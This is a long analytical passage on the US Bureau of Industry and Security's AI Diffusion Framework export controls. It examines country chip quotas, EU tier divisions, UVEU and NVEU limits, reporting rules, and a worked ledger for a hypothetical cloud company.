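The lower limit would have made it harder for genuine buyers to get chips. A university that wanted 500 H100s for medical research could order them under the exemption with a signed certificate and a few emails. Under the lower limit, its supplier would have had to apply for a license and wait for a review, and the chips would have counted against the national allocation. If the allocation had already run out, BIS would have applied its policy of denial. The university could then have applied for validated status, but BIS called that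 an "intensive application process", and few universities would want to go through it for one cluster.

The exemption was most valuable in countries that had used up their allocation, because it was the only simple route left. A much lower limit on the size of exempt orders would have made the country allocation stricter for the buyers BIS was least worried about.

Better records would have been a less burdensome change. BIS could have kept the limit at 26.9 million TPP but asked for the quantity, address and operator's name on every certificate, and published the total of small orders alongside each country's licensed TPP. Officials would then have noticed sooner if 30 new companies had all ordered 1,700 chips for the same building, though this would not have stopped a determined fraud.

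### Equal quotas for unequal countries

BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same default allocation, regardless of its population, economy or existing computing industry. India has about 1.45 billion people and Malta about 570,000. An allocation of 50,000 H100s comes to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta.

Malta would have struggled to use its allocation. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them would need 35 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, a heavy load for a small island. In India, a few large companies could have used up the national allocation.

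An equal quota makes more sense if the aim is to limit the size of clusters, because a model trained on 50,000 chips is as capable and as dangerous in Malta as it is in India. But the White House also promised that the allocation would leave enough technology to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, and the amount each country needs for that depends on how many people and businesses it has.

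Dividing the chips by population would have created a different problem, because some countries' shares would have been very large and others very small. The allocations for the roughly 120 Tier 2 countries added up to about 6 million H100s. India has more than a quarter of the people in those countries, so its share would have exceeded 1.5 million H100s, nearly five times the highest ceiling for a National Validated End User. Malta's would have been around 700, less than half the limit for a small order. BIS could have combined a minimum for small countries with a larger allocation for big ones, but it would have had to defend a separate figure for each government.

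Countries could not trade their allocations, so Malta could not sell its unused TPP to India. But BIS counted chips against the host country's allocation, so an Indian company could have applied to build in Malta and use Malta's allocation. With sites in ten Tier 2 countries, it could have obtained licenses for up to 500,000 H100s if no other buyers had used those allocations and BIS had approved every application. The equal quota thus favored companies that could build abroad over those that needed their computers at home.

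### The division within the European Union

BIS placed ten of the EU's 27 members in Tier 1. Other members, including Austria, Czechia, Malta, Poland and Portugal, were under quotas. Poland, with about 37 million people, had the same quota as Malta, while Ireland, with about 5 million, had none.

BIS did not explain how each EU country had met or failed its two criteria for Tier 1. The criterion on measures against diversion is hard to apply within the EU because its members share one regulation on exports of sensitive goods. However, national authorities issue the licenses, and some may enforce the regulation better than others.

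The division also split the EU's single market. A German company could obtain chips for its data center in Frankfurt without a license, but it would need the US government's permission to later reexport some of them to its own site in Warsaw.

The regulation was unclear about companies headquartered in one tier that wanted to build in the other. Applications to send chips to a Tier 1 country, or to a company headquartered in one, had a presumption of approval and no quota. The quota policy covered applications to send chips to a Tier 2 country or to a company headquartered in one. A German company applying to build a data center in Warsaw fell under both rules, as did a Polish company applying to build one in Frankfurt, because Germany was in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2.

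BIS counted chips toward the host country's allocation, which settles part of the question. Chips for the German company in Warsaw would count toward Poland's allocation, while Germany had no allocation for the Polish company's chips to count toward. Once Poland's allocation ran out, however, the German company could still expect approval under one paragraph but faced a policy of denial under the next. BIS wrote in the preamble that it would presume approval for buyers "headquartered or located in" Tier 1, which supports the company. The White House fact sheet supports the opposite reading, since it applied the limit of 50,000 chips to all buyers located outside the close allies unless they had validated status.

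## Limits for approved data-center operators

BIS set different limits for the two kinds of approved data-center operator. The limits for a Universal Validated End User (UVEU) were percentages of its own computing power. The limit for a National Validated End User (NVEU) was a set amount of computing power, which increased on a schedule that BIS published in advance.

### Who could apply

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, a company could apply for UVEU status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a Tier 1 country. An NVEU needed a separate approval for each country, so a Brazilian company building in Brazil, Chile and Mexico would have needed three.

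Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that BIS created no way for a country to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Most companies from Tier 2 could therefore get no better than NVEU status, however good their security. But a company could qualify for UVEU status if either it or its ultimate parent was in Tier 1, whereas the Tier 1 exception required both to be. On that wording, the German subsidiary of a Brazilian group could have applied for UVEU status, although BIS could have refused because of its foreign relationships.

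Morrison Foerster described NVEU status as open to companies ineligible for UVEU status. BIS described it more broadly, saying in its published FAQ that any company from outside Tier 3 could apply, "with certain limitations". An American or Dutch company could thus choose the national route, which was much more generous for a small company.

The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, that company needed approval too. In the preamble, BIS asked only that both have some kind of validated status, but under the regulation the operator of a UVEU's chips had to be a UVEU itself. This difference could have affected partnerships between American and local companies. Before the rule, the Emirati company G42 had partnered with Microsoft in exchange for access to Nvidia chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global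 Spread* (2025). If G42 had operated Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi, NVEU status would have been enough for G42 under the preamble. Under the regulation, it would have needed UVEU status, which an Emirati company without a Tier 1 parent could not get.

BIS aimed to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days and promised not to add requirements beyond its standard list when first approving them. It set no such target for NVEUs, and it could add conditions depending on the risks in the host country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that this difference would have displaced local companies. The owner of a new data center in Malaysia would have had loans to repay while waiting for approval, so it would probably have leased the building to a UVEU that could install chips immediately.

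A universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new location, so a Malaysian landlord could have waited six months for its American tenant's chips. The tenant could have shipped them sooner only to a site that BIS had already approved.

### The three percentages for UVEUs

The UVEU limits are in paragraph 6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. A UVEU could not transfer or install:

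- more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1;
- more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1;
- more than 50 percent outside the United States, if the company had its headquarters there.

The total was the combined TPP of all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. It did not include chips they rented.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 of them outside the United States. Up to 250,000 of those could have been outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. If the company had placed 250,000 in Tier 2, it could have placed only another 250,000 in allied countries and would have had to keep the remaining 500,000 in the United States.

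The rule set no limit for any individual ally, so the company could have put all of the second 250,000 in Ireland. In Tier 2, it would have needed sites in at least four countries to use its full 25 percent, because three countries at 7 percent each total only 21 percent.

A French company of the same size also had to keep 750,000 H100s in Tier 1, but they could be in any Tier 1 country, and none had to be in France. BIS required only companies headquartered in the United States to keep half of their H100s there, although the Carnegie Endowment describes this requirement as if it applied to every UVEU.

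### Growing at the limit

An operator that had reached the 7 percent limit in one country could still expand there, but only if it expanded much more elsewhere. Let *T* be its worldwide total, so that it has 0.07*T* in the country. If it adds one chip there and *x* identical chips elsewhere, it stays within the limit if:

0.07*T* + 1 ≤ 0.07 × (*T* + 1 + *x*)

This gives *x* ≥ 1/0.07 − 1, or about 13.3. For each chip it added in Malaysia, the operator had to add about 13 in other countries. By the same calculation, an operator at the 25 percent limit had to add three chips in Tier 1 for each one it added outside Tier 1. An American company at the 50 percent limit had to add one chip in the United States for each one it added abroad.

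An American company at all three limits could have kept growing by dividing every 100 new chips in the following way:

- 7 in the Tier 2 country where it had reached its limit;
- 18 in other Tier 2 countries;
- 25 in allied Tier 1 countries;
- 50 in the United States.

BIS measured the shares in TPP, so upgrading chips at home also raised an operator's limits abroad. If the company with one million H100s replaced 200,000 of them in Texas with the same number of chips that each had four times the TPP, its total would rise to the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s. Its limit in each Tier 2 country would rise from 70,000 to 112,000 without any new buildings. Sending the newest chips abroad and keeping the old ones at home would use up the foreign share faster.

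Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS judged would probably take it over the 7 percent limit. CSIS prices 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. If half of Oracle's investment went to chips at that price, it would buy 130,000. By a rough calculation, Oracle would then need the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s worldwide to stay within the limit. Oracle could have built more in Tier 1 to stay under it, but that would have required large new investments.

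### Reasons for the percentages

In the preamble, BIS stated the three percentages without explaining how it had calculated them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted the limits to let American companies keep building abroad without moving US computing power to states that were neither democratic nor allied. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), a RAND paper, describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" that the government was using to shape how AI spread around the world. Both accounts explain why BIS would want most chips to stay in Tier 1, but a limit of 5 or 10 percent per country could have served that purpose as well as 7.

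The larger percentages were close to the industry's existing distribution of capacity. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States had over 50 percent of the world's AI data-center capacity and Tier 1 had more than 75 percent. BIS may therefore have meant to preserve this distribution as the industry grew. But the SemiAnalysis figures are worldwide totals, and BIS applied the limits to each company. A company concentrated in Southeast Asia could be far over the limit even if the industry as a whole was within it.

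The White House estimated that 7 percent would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", but that was true only for the largest companies. An operator would need the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s worldwide to place 200,000 in one Tier 2 country, while an operator with 100,000 worldwide could place 7,000.

### Leases, sales and joint ventures

Because the percentages were based on the chips a company owned, a sale could change its limit even if no chips moved. If the company with one million H100s sold 200,000 of its chips in the United States to a finance company and rented them back, it could still use all one million but would own only 800,000. Its limit outside Tier 1 would fall from 250,000 to 200,000.

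Chips that an American cloud company leased in Malaysia would count toward the owner's share instead of the cloud company's. If the owner was a universal validated end user (UVEU), it would need enough room under its own 7 percent limit, so the lease would only change which company's limit the chips counted against. An American cloud company that had reached its limit could also rent computing power from a Malaysian national validated end user (NVEU). Those chips would count toward the NVEU's ceiling and would not affect the American company's percentages.

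A company could also exceed the limits by selling or retiring old chips at home. If it had one million H100s, with 250,000 outside Tier 1, including 70,000 in Malaysia, selling 100,000 from a site in Texas would raise its share outside Tier 1 from 25 to 27.8 percent and its share in Malaysia from 7 to 7.8 percent.

BIS did not make clear whether this would break the rule. Paragraph 6 bars a company from transferring or installing too much computing power abroad, and a sale in Texas does neither. On that reading, the company could keep its foreign chips but could not add more until its percentages had fallen. The 50 percent limit adds the phrase "as measured on the reporting dates", which were 1 February and 1 August. This suggests that BIS would check how much the company had abroad on those days, whatever had caused the change, and that an American company could have gone over half in March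 and corrected this by August. Paragraph 6 gives no date for the other two limits.

Paragraph 6 does not define "subsidiary", which left the treatment of joint ventures unclear. Suppose an American company owned 900,000 H100s and half of a Saudi venture that owned another 100,000. If the venture counted as a subsidiary, the company would have 10 percent of its one million H100s in Saudi Arabia, which is over the limit. If it did not count, the company would have none there and could install 63,000 of its own. A company could therefore have had good reason to take a smaller stake in a foreign venture and leave control to its partner.

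Paragraph 6 also does not explicitly count the chips of sister companies. It counts only those of a company's parents and subsidiaries, whereas BIS named "other subsidiaries of the same parent" in the exception for factories and warehouses. Suppose a group has a social-media subsidiary that owns 900,000 H100s and a cloud subsidiary that owns 100,000. If the cloud subsidiary applied alone and its sister's chips did not count, it could place 7,000 in each Tier 2 country. If the parent applied, the limit would be 70,000.

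The opposite problem arose with the 50 percent limit, which covered only companies headquartered in the United States. An American group might have applied through its Irish subsidiary and argued that the limit did not apply. BIS could have rejected the application, but the wording of paragraph 6 does not rule out such an approach.

### The quarterly ceilings for NVEUs

BIS published an NVEU ceiling for each quarter through 2026 and a single one for 2027. The table also gives each ceiling in H100s and the size of the worldwide fleet at which a UVEU's 7 percent limit would have equaled that ceiling.

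| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | H100s | UVEU fleet needed to match (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 571,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 857,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 1,143,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 1,429,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 1,714,000 |
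| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 2,429,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 3,143,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 3,857,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 4,571,000 |

The ceiling rose by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until the start of 2027, an eightfold increase over two years.

BIS said it set the ceilings after studying how large a cluster developers needed to train the biggest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It placed the ceilings "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the cluster it thought necessary for the most advanced models. The 2027 ceiling therefore implies that BIS expected the largest training clusters to reach roughly 320,000 H100s in 2026. BIS did not include its analysis in the preamble, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

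The comparison was also imprecise because a ceiling covered all of an operator's chips in the country, and a cloud company would need many of them to serve customers. The company's largest training cluster would therefore have been smaller than its ceiling and more than a year behind the frontier.

The ceilings did not prevent an NVEU from training a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 40,000 H100s would take about 73 days to perform that many operations, and 320,000 would take about nine days. A separate condition barred approved operators from training such models outside Tier 1 without permission. The ceilings were more useful as a safeguard in case an operator violated that condition, because they limited how large a model it could then train.

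CSIS argues that newer hardware would have made the ceilings much tighter, since 320,000 H100s equal only 84,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in computing power. But as with the country quotas, the ceilings would have allowed the same total computing power with fewer, faster chips. They would have become tighter only if leading developers expanded faster than BIS expected.

### Replacing, selling and moving chips

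Unlike the country allocation, the NVEU ceiling limited the installed base. An operator with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026, when its ceiling rose to 120,000. If 5,000 of its old chips had failed and it had sold another 10,000, it could add 35,000.

This credit for lost and resold chips follows from BIS's aim of limiting how much computing power an operator had in one place, since a broken chip provides none. The credit also let operators replace old chips without using up more of their limit. The White House described NVEU status as permission to purchase the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s over two years, but total purchases could have been higher. An operator that installed 100,000 in 2025 and replaced them all in 2027 could have bought 420,000 by the end of that year.

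An operator could also carry unused allowance forward. If it installed nothing in 2025, it could install 120,000 in early 2026. Unlike an ordinary buyer, it did not risk losing that allowance to other buyers while it waited.

An approved operator could move chips to another of its own approved sites, but any other transfer, including a sale, needed separate authorization. If an NVEU in Chile obtained a license to sell 10,000 H100s to a Chilean company without validated status, the sale would free up room under the NVEU's ceiling and use a fifth of Chile's allocation.

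BIS was less clear about whether chips that an operator had acquired before the rule counted toward its limit. An installed base would normally include them. But BIS wrote in the preamble that it would count exports against the country allocations from the rule's effective date, "as with" the limits for validated operators, which suggests that earlier chips would not count. An Emirati company that already had 15,000 H100s could have added only 25,000 in early 2025 if those chips counted, or 40,000 if they did not.

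### Several operators in one country

An NVEU's chips did not count against the country allocation, but BIS did not explain whether the country would regain any allocation the company had used before its approval. BIS also set no limit on the number of NVEUs in a country or on their combined chips. Three NVEUs could together have had the equivalent of 960,000 H100s in 2027, more than 19 times the country's allocation for ordinary buyers. Two UVEUs with fleets of 3 million H100s each could have added 210,000 each, bringing the total for approved operators to 1.38 million.

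Rhodium Group concluded that Tier 2 countries could "circumvent the compute cap" by working with American cloud companies that the US government had vetted. BIS intended this effect. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US policymakers wanted cloud companies to act as gatekeepers, and they expanded the validated end-user program so that trusted local companies could do the same. The number of chips in a country would then depend mostly on how many operators BIS approved.

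It was unclear whether one corporate group could have several ceilings in the same country. BIS described the ceiling as "per-company" in its table but "per-NVEU" in the regulation's text. It instructed UVEUs to add up the chips of parents and subsidiaries but gave no such instruction for NVEUs. A Saudi group might have tried to get two subsidiaries approved and install 640,000 H100s in 2027 instead of 320,000. BIS would probably have noticed, since operators had to report the chips of their whole group, and it could have refused the second application.

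BIS required companies that would jointly own and operate a data center to submit a joint application. This suggests that the venture would have one ceiling, but it leaves unclear whether each partner could also have its own ceiling for other sites in the country.

### Percentages compared with fixed ceilings

A UVEU needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide before it could place as many chips in one Tier 2 country as an NVEU could have there in 2027. The UVEU's main advantage was that it did not have to apply again for each country.

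The same events also affected the two kinds of limit differently. In the table, a UVEU has reached its 7 percent limit in one country and an NVEU has reached its ceiling there.

| Event | Room for the UVEU in that country | Room for the NVEU in that country |
|---|---|---|
| It buys 10,000 H100s for a site in the United States | Rises by 700 | No change |
| It loses 10,000 H100s in the United States | Falls by 700 | No change |
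| It loses 10,000 H100s in that country | Rises by 9,300 | Rises by 10,000 |
| A new quarter begins in 2026 | No change | Rises by 20,000 to 50,000 |

Because these limits were percentages, BIS did not have to predict how fast the industry would grow. If cloud companies doubled their fleets, their foreign limits doubled too. But the percentages did not limit the absolute size of a foreign cluster. An operator with 10 million H100s could have put 700,000 in one Tier 2 country, more than twice what BIS thought safe for an NVEU in 2027. BIS may have considered that acceptable because these companies had their headquarters or ultimate parents in Tier 1.

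The fixed ceilings let BIS know the most that any one NVEU could have in a country, but BIS had to forecast the frontier three years ahead to set them. The ceilings did not limit an NVEU's total across countries. With separate approvals in ten countries, one company could have had 3.2 million H100s in 2027, while a UVEU with the same number worldwide could have kept only 800,000 of them outside Tier 1.

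The percentage limits were hardest on small companies that had built mainly abroad. A hypothetical Dutch cloud company with 20,000 H100s, 16,000 of them in Portugal, would have been allowed only 1,400 there as a UVEU. To keep all 16,000 within the 7 percent limit, it would have needed about 229,000 chips worldwide, more than 11 times as many as it had. If BIS applied paragraph 6 only to new transfers and installations, the company could have kept its existing chips in Portugal but not added any.

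The Dutch company might even have been better off without UVEU status. The small-order exemption of about 1,700 H100s a year was more than 7 percent of any fleet smaller than about 24,300 H100s. Paragraph 6 does not exclude small orders from a UVEU's foreign share, so UVEU status could have prevented the company from making purchases that an unapproved competitor could still make.

NVEU status would have suited the Dutch company much better. Its ceiling in Portugal would have been 40,000 H100s in early 2025, enough for its existing 16,000 and another 24,000. But if Morrison Foerster's narrower reading of who could apply were correct, the company could not have become an NVEU, because it was eligible for UVEU status. A Portuguese competitor of the same size could then have had more than 28 times as many chips in Portugal.

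### Agreements with host governments

BIS was inconsistent about whether an NVEU needed an agreement between governments. Under section 748.15, assurances from the host country's government "may be sought" before approval. Under paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10, a company from Tier 2 could become an NVEU only if there was "a government-to-government arrangement" between its own government and the United States. CSIS reports that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure an assurance first, which is closer to section 748.15.

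The two passages may refer to different governments. If a Brazilian company applied to build in Chile, paragraph 12 would seem to require an arrangement with Brazil, while section 748.15 would let US officials also ask Chile for assurances. This reading does not resolve the conflict for a Brazilian company that wants to build in Brazil, because Brazil's assurances would be required under paragraph 12 but optional under section 748.15.

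Paragraph 12 makes the arrangement a condition of eligibility, so a cautious applicant would have assumed that it needed one. Its chances would then have depended on diplomacy it could not control. The condition applies only to companies from outside Tier 1, so a Portuguese company applying for NVEU status to build in Portugal faced it, while a Dutch company applying to build in the same city did not.

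If either government withdrew from the arrangement after an operator had been approved, BIS could revoke the status of the NVEUs that depended on it and, "as appropriate", stop UVEUs from operating in the country. Paragraph 12 does not specify what would happen to the chips these operators had already installed.

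## What approved operators had to certify and report

An approved operator had to calculate where it stood under these limits and report the result to BIS. It also had to supply evidence about its owners, suppliers, staff and security, both when it applied and for as long as it kept its status. Suppose an American company called Calder Cloud owns 400,000 H100s, including 24,000 in Malaysia and 16,000 in Poland, and wants to expand in both countries as a Universal Validated End User (UVEU).

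### The application

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what the application must contain. Like any applicant for validated status, Calder had to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, classify each item it wanted under the control list, and give the address where it would use each one. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting the restrictions on use, the record-keeping rules and on-site reviews by US officials.

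An operator of data centers also had to provide:

- its reasons for needing the controlled items, and the amount of computing power that each intended use required;
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access at each site;
- a description of its network and service providers;
- details of any business with companies on the Entity List, or with governments and militaries in Tier 3;
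- its plan for keeping certain Chinese equipment out of its supply chain.

A National Validated End User (NVEU) also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented this, and explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS had asked every data-center applicant for a customer list. From January 2025 it asked only NVEUs, so a Malaysian competitor would have had to name its customers to the US government, but Calder would not.

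The End-User Review Committee, with officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, reviewed applications. It considered the applicant's export-control record, technology plans and relationships with other companies, and could inspect a site before deciding. If the committee approved an application, BIS sent a letter naming the permitted items. A company that was refused could still apply for ordinary licenses.

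BIS's 30-day target for UVEU decisions applied only to complete applications, so a missing security plan could have delayed the start of the count. Calder also had good reason to include every planned site in its application, because BIS intended to list those addresses when it approved the company. Chips could then have gone to those sites immediately, without the 180-day wait for a site added later.

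### Security and staff

Calder's data centers had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* adds nine controls to those requirements. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. Large American cloud companies already sell to federal agencies and know this process well, but a Malaysian operator with no such customers would have had little reason to go through it before.

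BIS did not allow windows in the core server areas. Each site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing its chips, and software and hardware to detect tampering.

Operators had to vet everyone who could enter a data center without an escort. They were to exclude anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, or for a company on the Entity List. Under that wording, Calder could not have given an unescorted pass to an engineer who had ever worked for Huawei. It could have given a pass to someone who had worked for a Chinese company not on the Entity List, after additional vetting.

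BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements for data-center security, AI cybersecurity and personnel. An operator only had to certify in its application that it would meet them by then. Calder could therefore have received chips for several months before its first outside assessment.

### Suppliers and owners

The rules on suppliers and owners had no such delay. Calder had to show that it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3, and on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk. BIS did not define "dependency," so Calder could not tell from the text whether it had to replace a Chinese router in a sales office that had no connection to its data centers.

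Calder, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to follow the US rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology. These rules normally bind Americans, but BIS applied them to every validated operator, including a Malaysian company with no American owners. Operators had to tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation with Tier 3 companies.

They had to report any shares or debt held by a Tier 3 company or a sanctioned party. Investments in companies whose shares trade mainly on a Tier 1 exchange were exempt if they were under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the limit was therefore $1 million. If Calder were worth $50 billion, it would have had to report a Chinese fund that held $2 million of its shares, or 0.004 percent of the company. Listed companies often do not know the names of such small shareholders.

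### Two reporting calendars

BIS required operators to file two overlapping sets of half-yearly reports. It introduced the first set in October 2024. In January 2025, it kept that set but dropped the requirement to describe how operators were using their computing power, and it added a second set in paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10.

| | Inventory report | Chip accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 748.15(f) | Supplement No. 10, paragraph 10 |
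| Due dates | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |
| Period | Six months to 31 December or 30 June | Not specified |
| Items | Eligible data-center items that the operator had received | Chips at or above the 3A090.a threshold |
| Companies | The approved operator | The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries |
| Other contents | Dates of receipt and, for NVEUs, current customers | Chips by facility, total computing power, losses and resales |

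The inventory report had a clear closing date and two weeks for preparation. For the chip accounting, BIS gave only the due date. It measured the 50 percent limit "on the reporting dates", which suggests that it wanted figures as of 1 February itself, rather than 31 December figures filed on 1 February. If so, Calder would have had to count its chips worldwide and report the total on the same day. In practice, it would have needed a register that recorded each chip's owner, location and status as they changed.

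The first inventory report after the compliance date would have been due on 15 July 2025, and the first chip accounting on 1 August. BIS dropped enforcement in May, so operators never faced penalties for failing to file the new accounts.

### The facilities that belonged in the count

Paragraph 10 requires a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" of the whole corporate group. Part (a) covers the types and quantities of chips that the group had purchased, received approval to export, reexported or transferred, and installed. But it excludes installations in Macau, the D:5 countries and "countries not listed" in Tier 1. Taken literally, this leaves only Tier 1, so Calder would have had to list its chips in Texas and Dublin by facility but not those in Malaysia and Poland, where the tightest limits applied.

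The word "not" is probably a mistake. Without it, part (a) would cover only installations in Tier 2. Part (b) asks for a breakdown of the group's total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, so BIS could have divided the Tier 2 figures from part (a) by that total to calculate the operator's shares. The literal wording also makes no sense for an NVEU with all its data centers in Malaysia, which would have had no installations to report under part (a). BIS had not corrected the wording as of August 2026.

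A cautious operator would have listed every facility, since the opening words call for a complete account. An operator that followed part (a) literally would still have had to include its Tier 2 chips in the breakdown under part (b), but BIS did not say the breakdown had to be by country. If Calder had reported one combined figure for Malaysia and Poland, BIS could have checked the 25 percent limit but not the 7 percent limit.

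Part (b) also includes chips that the operator had transferred but not yet installed. If 500 H100s left Malaysia on 30 July and were still in transit to Poland on 1 August, they would count toward Calder's total but not toward the installed chips at either site. The register would have needed a separate entry for chips in transit.

### Moves, losses and disposal

Calder had to notify BIS 60 days before using its UVEU status to move chips from one country to another, and 60 days before building or equipping a data center in a country it had not previously reported. BIS could respond by requiring a license or setting conditions for entry into the country. BIS's promise not to add requirements beyond the standard list covered only the original application.

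For a new site in a new country, Calder therefore had to notify BIS at least 60 days before construction and at least 180 days before the first shipment. If it planned to install chips soon after starting construction, the 180-day period would have determined the schedule.

For chips in transit, the operator and its supplier had to agree on a security plan, use validated shipping companies and keep a record of who had custody. The operator had to inspect and count the chips on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. BIS did not specify whether the 30 days began with the incident or its discovery. The deadline appears only in the paragraph on shipping, so it is unclear whether it also applied to chips that disappeared from a data center after installation. The operator would have had to include such a loss in its next half-yearly account either way.

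The half-yearly account had to cover attrition, which BIS defined to include relocation and resale as well as loss, damage and failure. Relocation moves chips between facilities without changing the group's total. Resale reduces that total, but the chips still work for their new owner. A failed chip provides no computing power, but the operator still owns it and may keep it in storage for months.

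Operators also needed a verifiable procedure for wiping and disposing of old chips to ensure that the chips would not enable prohibited activities, "including by exceeding relevant caps". The requirement would have prevented an operator from writing off 1,000 working H100s as scrap and handing them to a company that had already reached its limit.

The operator had to keep all these records for five years and show them to BIS on request. Paragraph 11 does not specify when the five years begin. If they began at purchase, Calder could have thrown away the records for a chip it was still using and counting. It would have been safer to keep them until five years after it disposed of the chip.

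### Calder's ledger for two periods

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and Calder had won approval by August 2025. The ledger below tracks Calder's chips through two reporting periods. For simplicity, it counts chips in H100s, though a real ledger would use TPP and show each data center separately.

| | United States | Ireland | Poland | Malaysia | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 August 2025 | 220,000 | 140,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 | 400,000 |
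| Receipts | +30,000 | +20,000 | +4,000 | +6,000 | +60,000 |
| Failures | −2,000 | −1,500 | −200 | −300 | −4,000 |
| Stock on 1 February 2026 | 248,000 | 158,500 | 19,800 | 29,700 | 456,000 |
| Receipts | +10,000 | +12,000 | +2,000 | +4,000 | +28,000 |
| Transfers | 0 | 0 | +3,000 | −3,000 | 0 |
| Failures | −3,000 | −1,000 | −300 | −700 | −5,000 |
| Sales | −45,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −45,000 |
| Stock on 1 August 2026 | 210,000 | 169,500 | 24,500 | 30,000 | 434,000 |

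Dividing each closing stock by the group's total gives the shares that BIS limited:

| Share of the group's chips | Limit | 1 August 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 7% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Malaysia | 7% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| All countries outside Tier 1 | 25% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 45.0% | 45.6% | 51.6% |

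In the second period, Calder moves 3,000 chips from Malaysia to Poland after giving BIS 60 days' notice. Without this transfer, it would have finished with 33,000 in Malaysia, or 7.6 percent. Calder stays within both Tier 2 limits but exceeds the 50 percent limit on chips outside the United States because it sold 45,000 older chips in Texas. If it had kept them, its foreign share would have been 46.8 percent.

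Calder could have corrected this by installing another 14,000 H100s in the United States by 1 August, which would have brought the foreign share to exactly 50 percent. It could also have postponed the sale until 2 August, which would have given it until 1 February 2027 to bring its share back down if BIS tested the limit only on the reporting dates. Testing only on those dates would have given companies useful flexibility, since chips do not arrive at an even pace in every country, but it would also have let them arrange purchases and sales around two days a year. Calder would have had to check the Tier 2 limits, which had no such dates, before every foreign shipment.

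The result also depends on whether failed chips count. BIS deducted them from an NVEU's total but did not state that a UVEU's broken chips stopped counting before disposal. Suppose Calder still had all 9,000 failed chips in storage at the sites where they broke. If they counted, Calder would have 443,000 chips in total and 31,000 in Malaysia, and it could add only ten more there unless it expanded elsewhere.

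The two reporting calendars could also produce very different figures for the same site. Suppose Calder had acquired its original 24,000 Malaysian chips before it needed any authorization, and 2,000 of the 6,000 new ones arrived in January 2026. If the inventory report covered only items Calder had received as a validated operator, its January report would show 4,000 chips in Malaysia, while its February account would show 29,700. Both would be correct, because the February figure would also include the 24,000 older chips and the 2,000 January arrivals, minus the 300 failures.

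### License codes in customs filings

The government would also have had records from Calder's suppliers. The notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, issued on 29 January 2025, introduced code C76 in the Automated Export System for shipments to UVEUs and C77 for shipments to NVEUs. Officials could have searched for C76 shipments to Calder in Malaysia and compared them with the 6,000 receipts in its first-period ledger.

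The system would have returned an error if an exporter used either code for Macau or a D:5 country. C76 applied only to items on the list that BIS had approved for each operator. Under the notice, C77 applied to everything except certain military items and items that BIS controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. None of the checks in the notice covered quantity, so the system would not have stopped a shipment that took Calder above 7 percent in Malaysia.

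The filings would have matched only part of the ledger. Chips for Calder's American data centers never left the country, and those for Ireland could have shipped under the Tier 1 exception instead of C76. Chips that went directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia would not have passed through a US port. To cover shipments between foreign countries, BIS required reexporters to report twice a year on each validated customer they had supplied, giving the customer's address and the destination, quantity, value and classification of the goods. When Calder moved chips from Malaysia to Poland, it would probably have been a reexporter and had to file this report as well as its own accounts.

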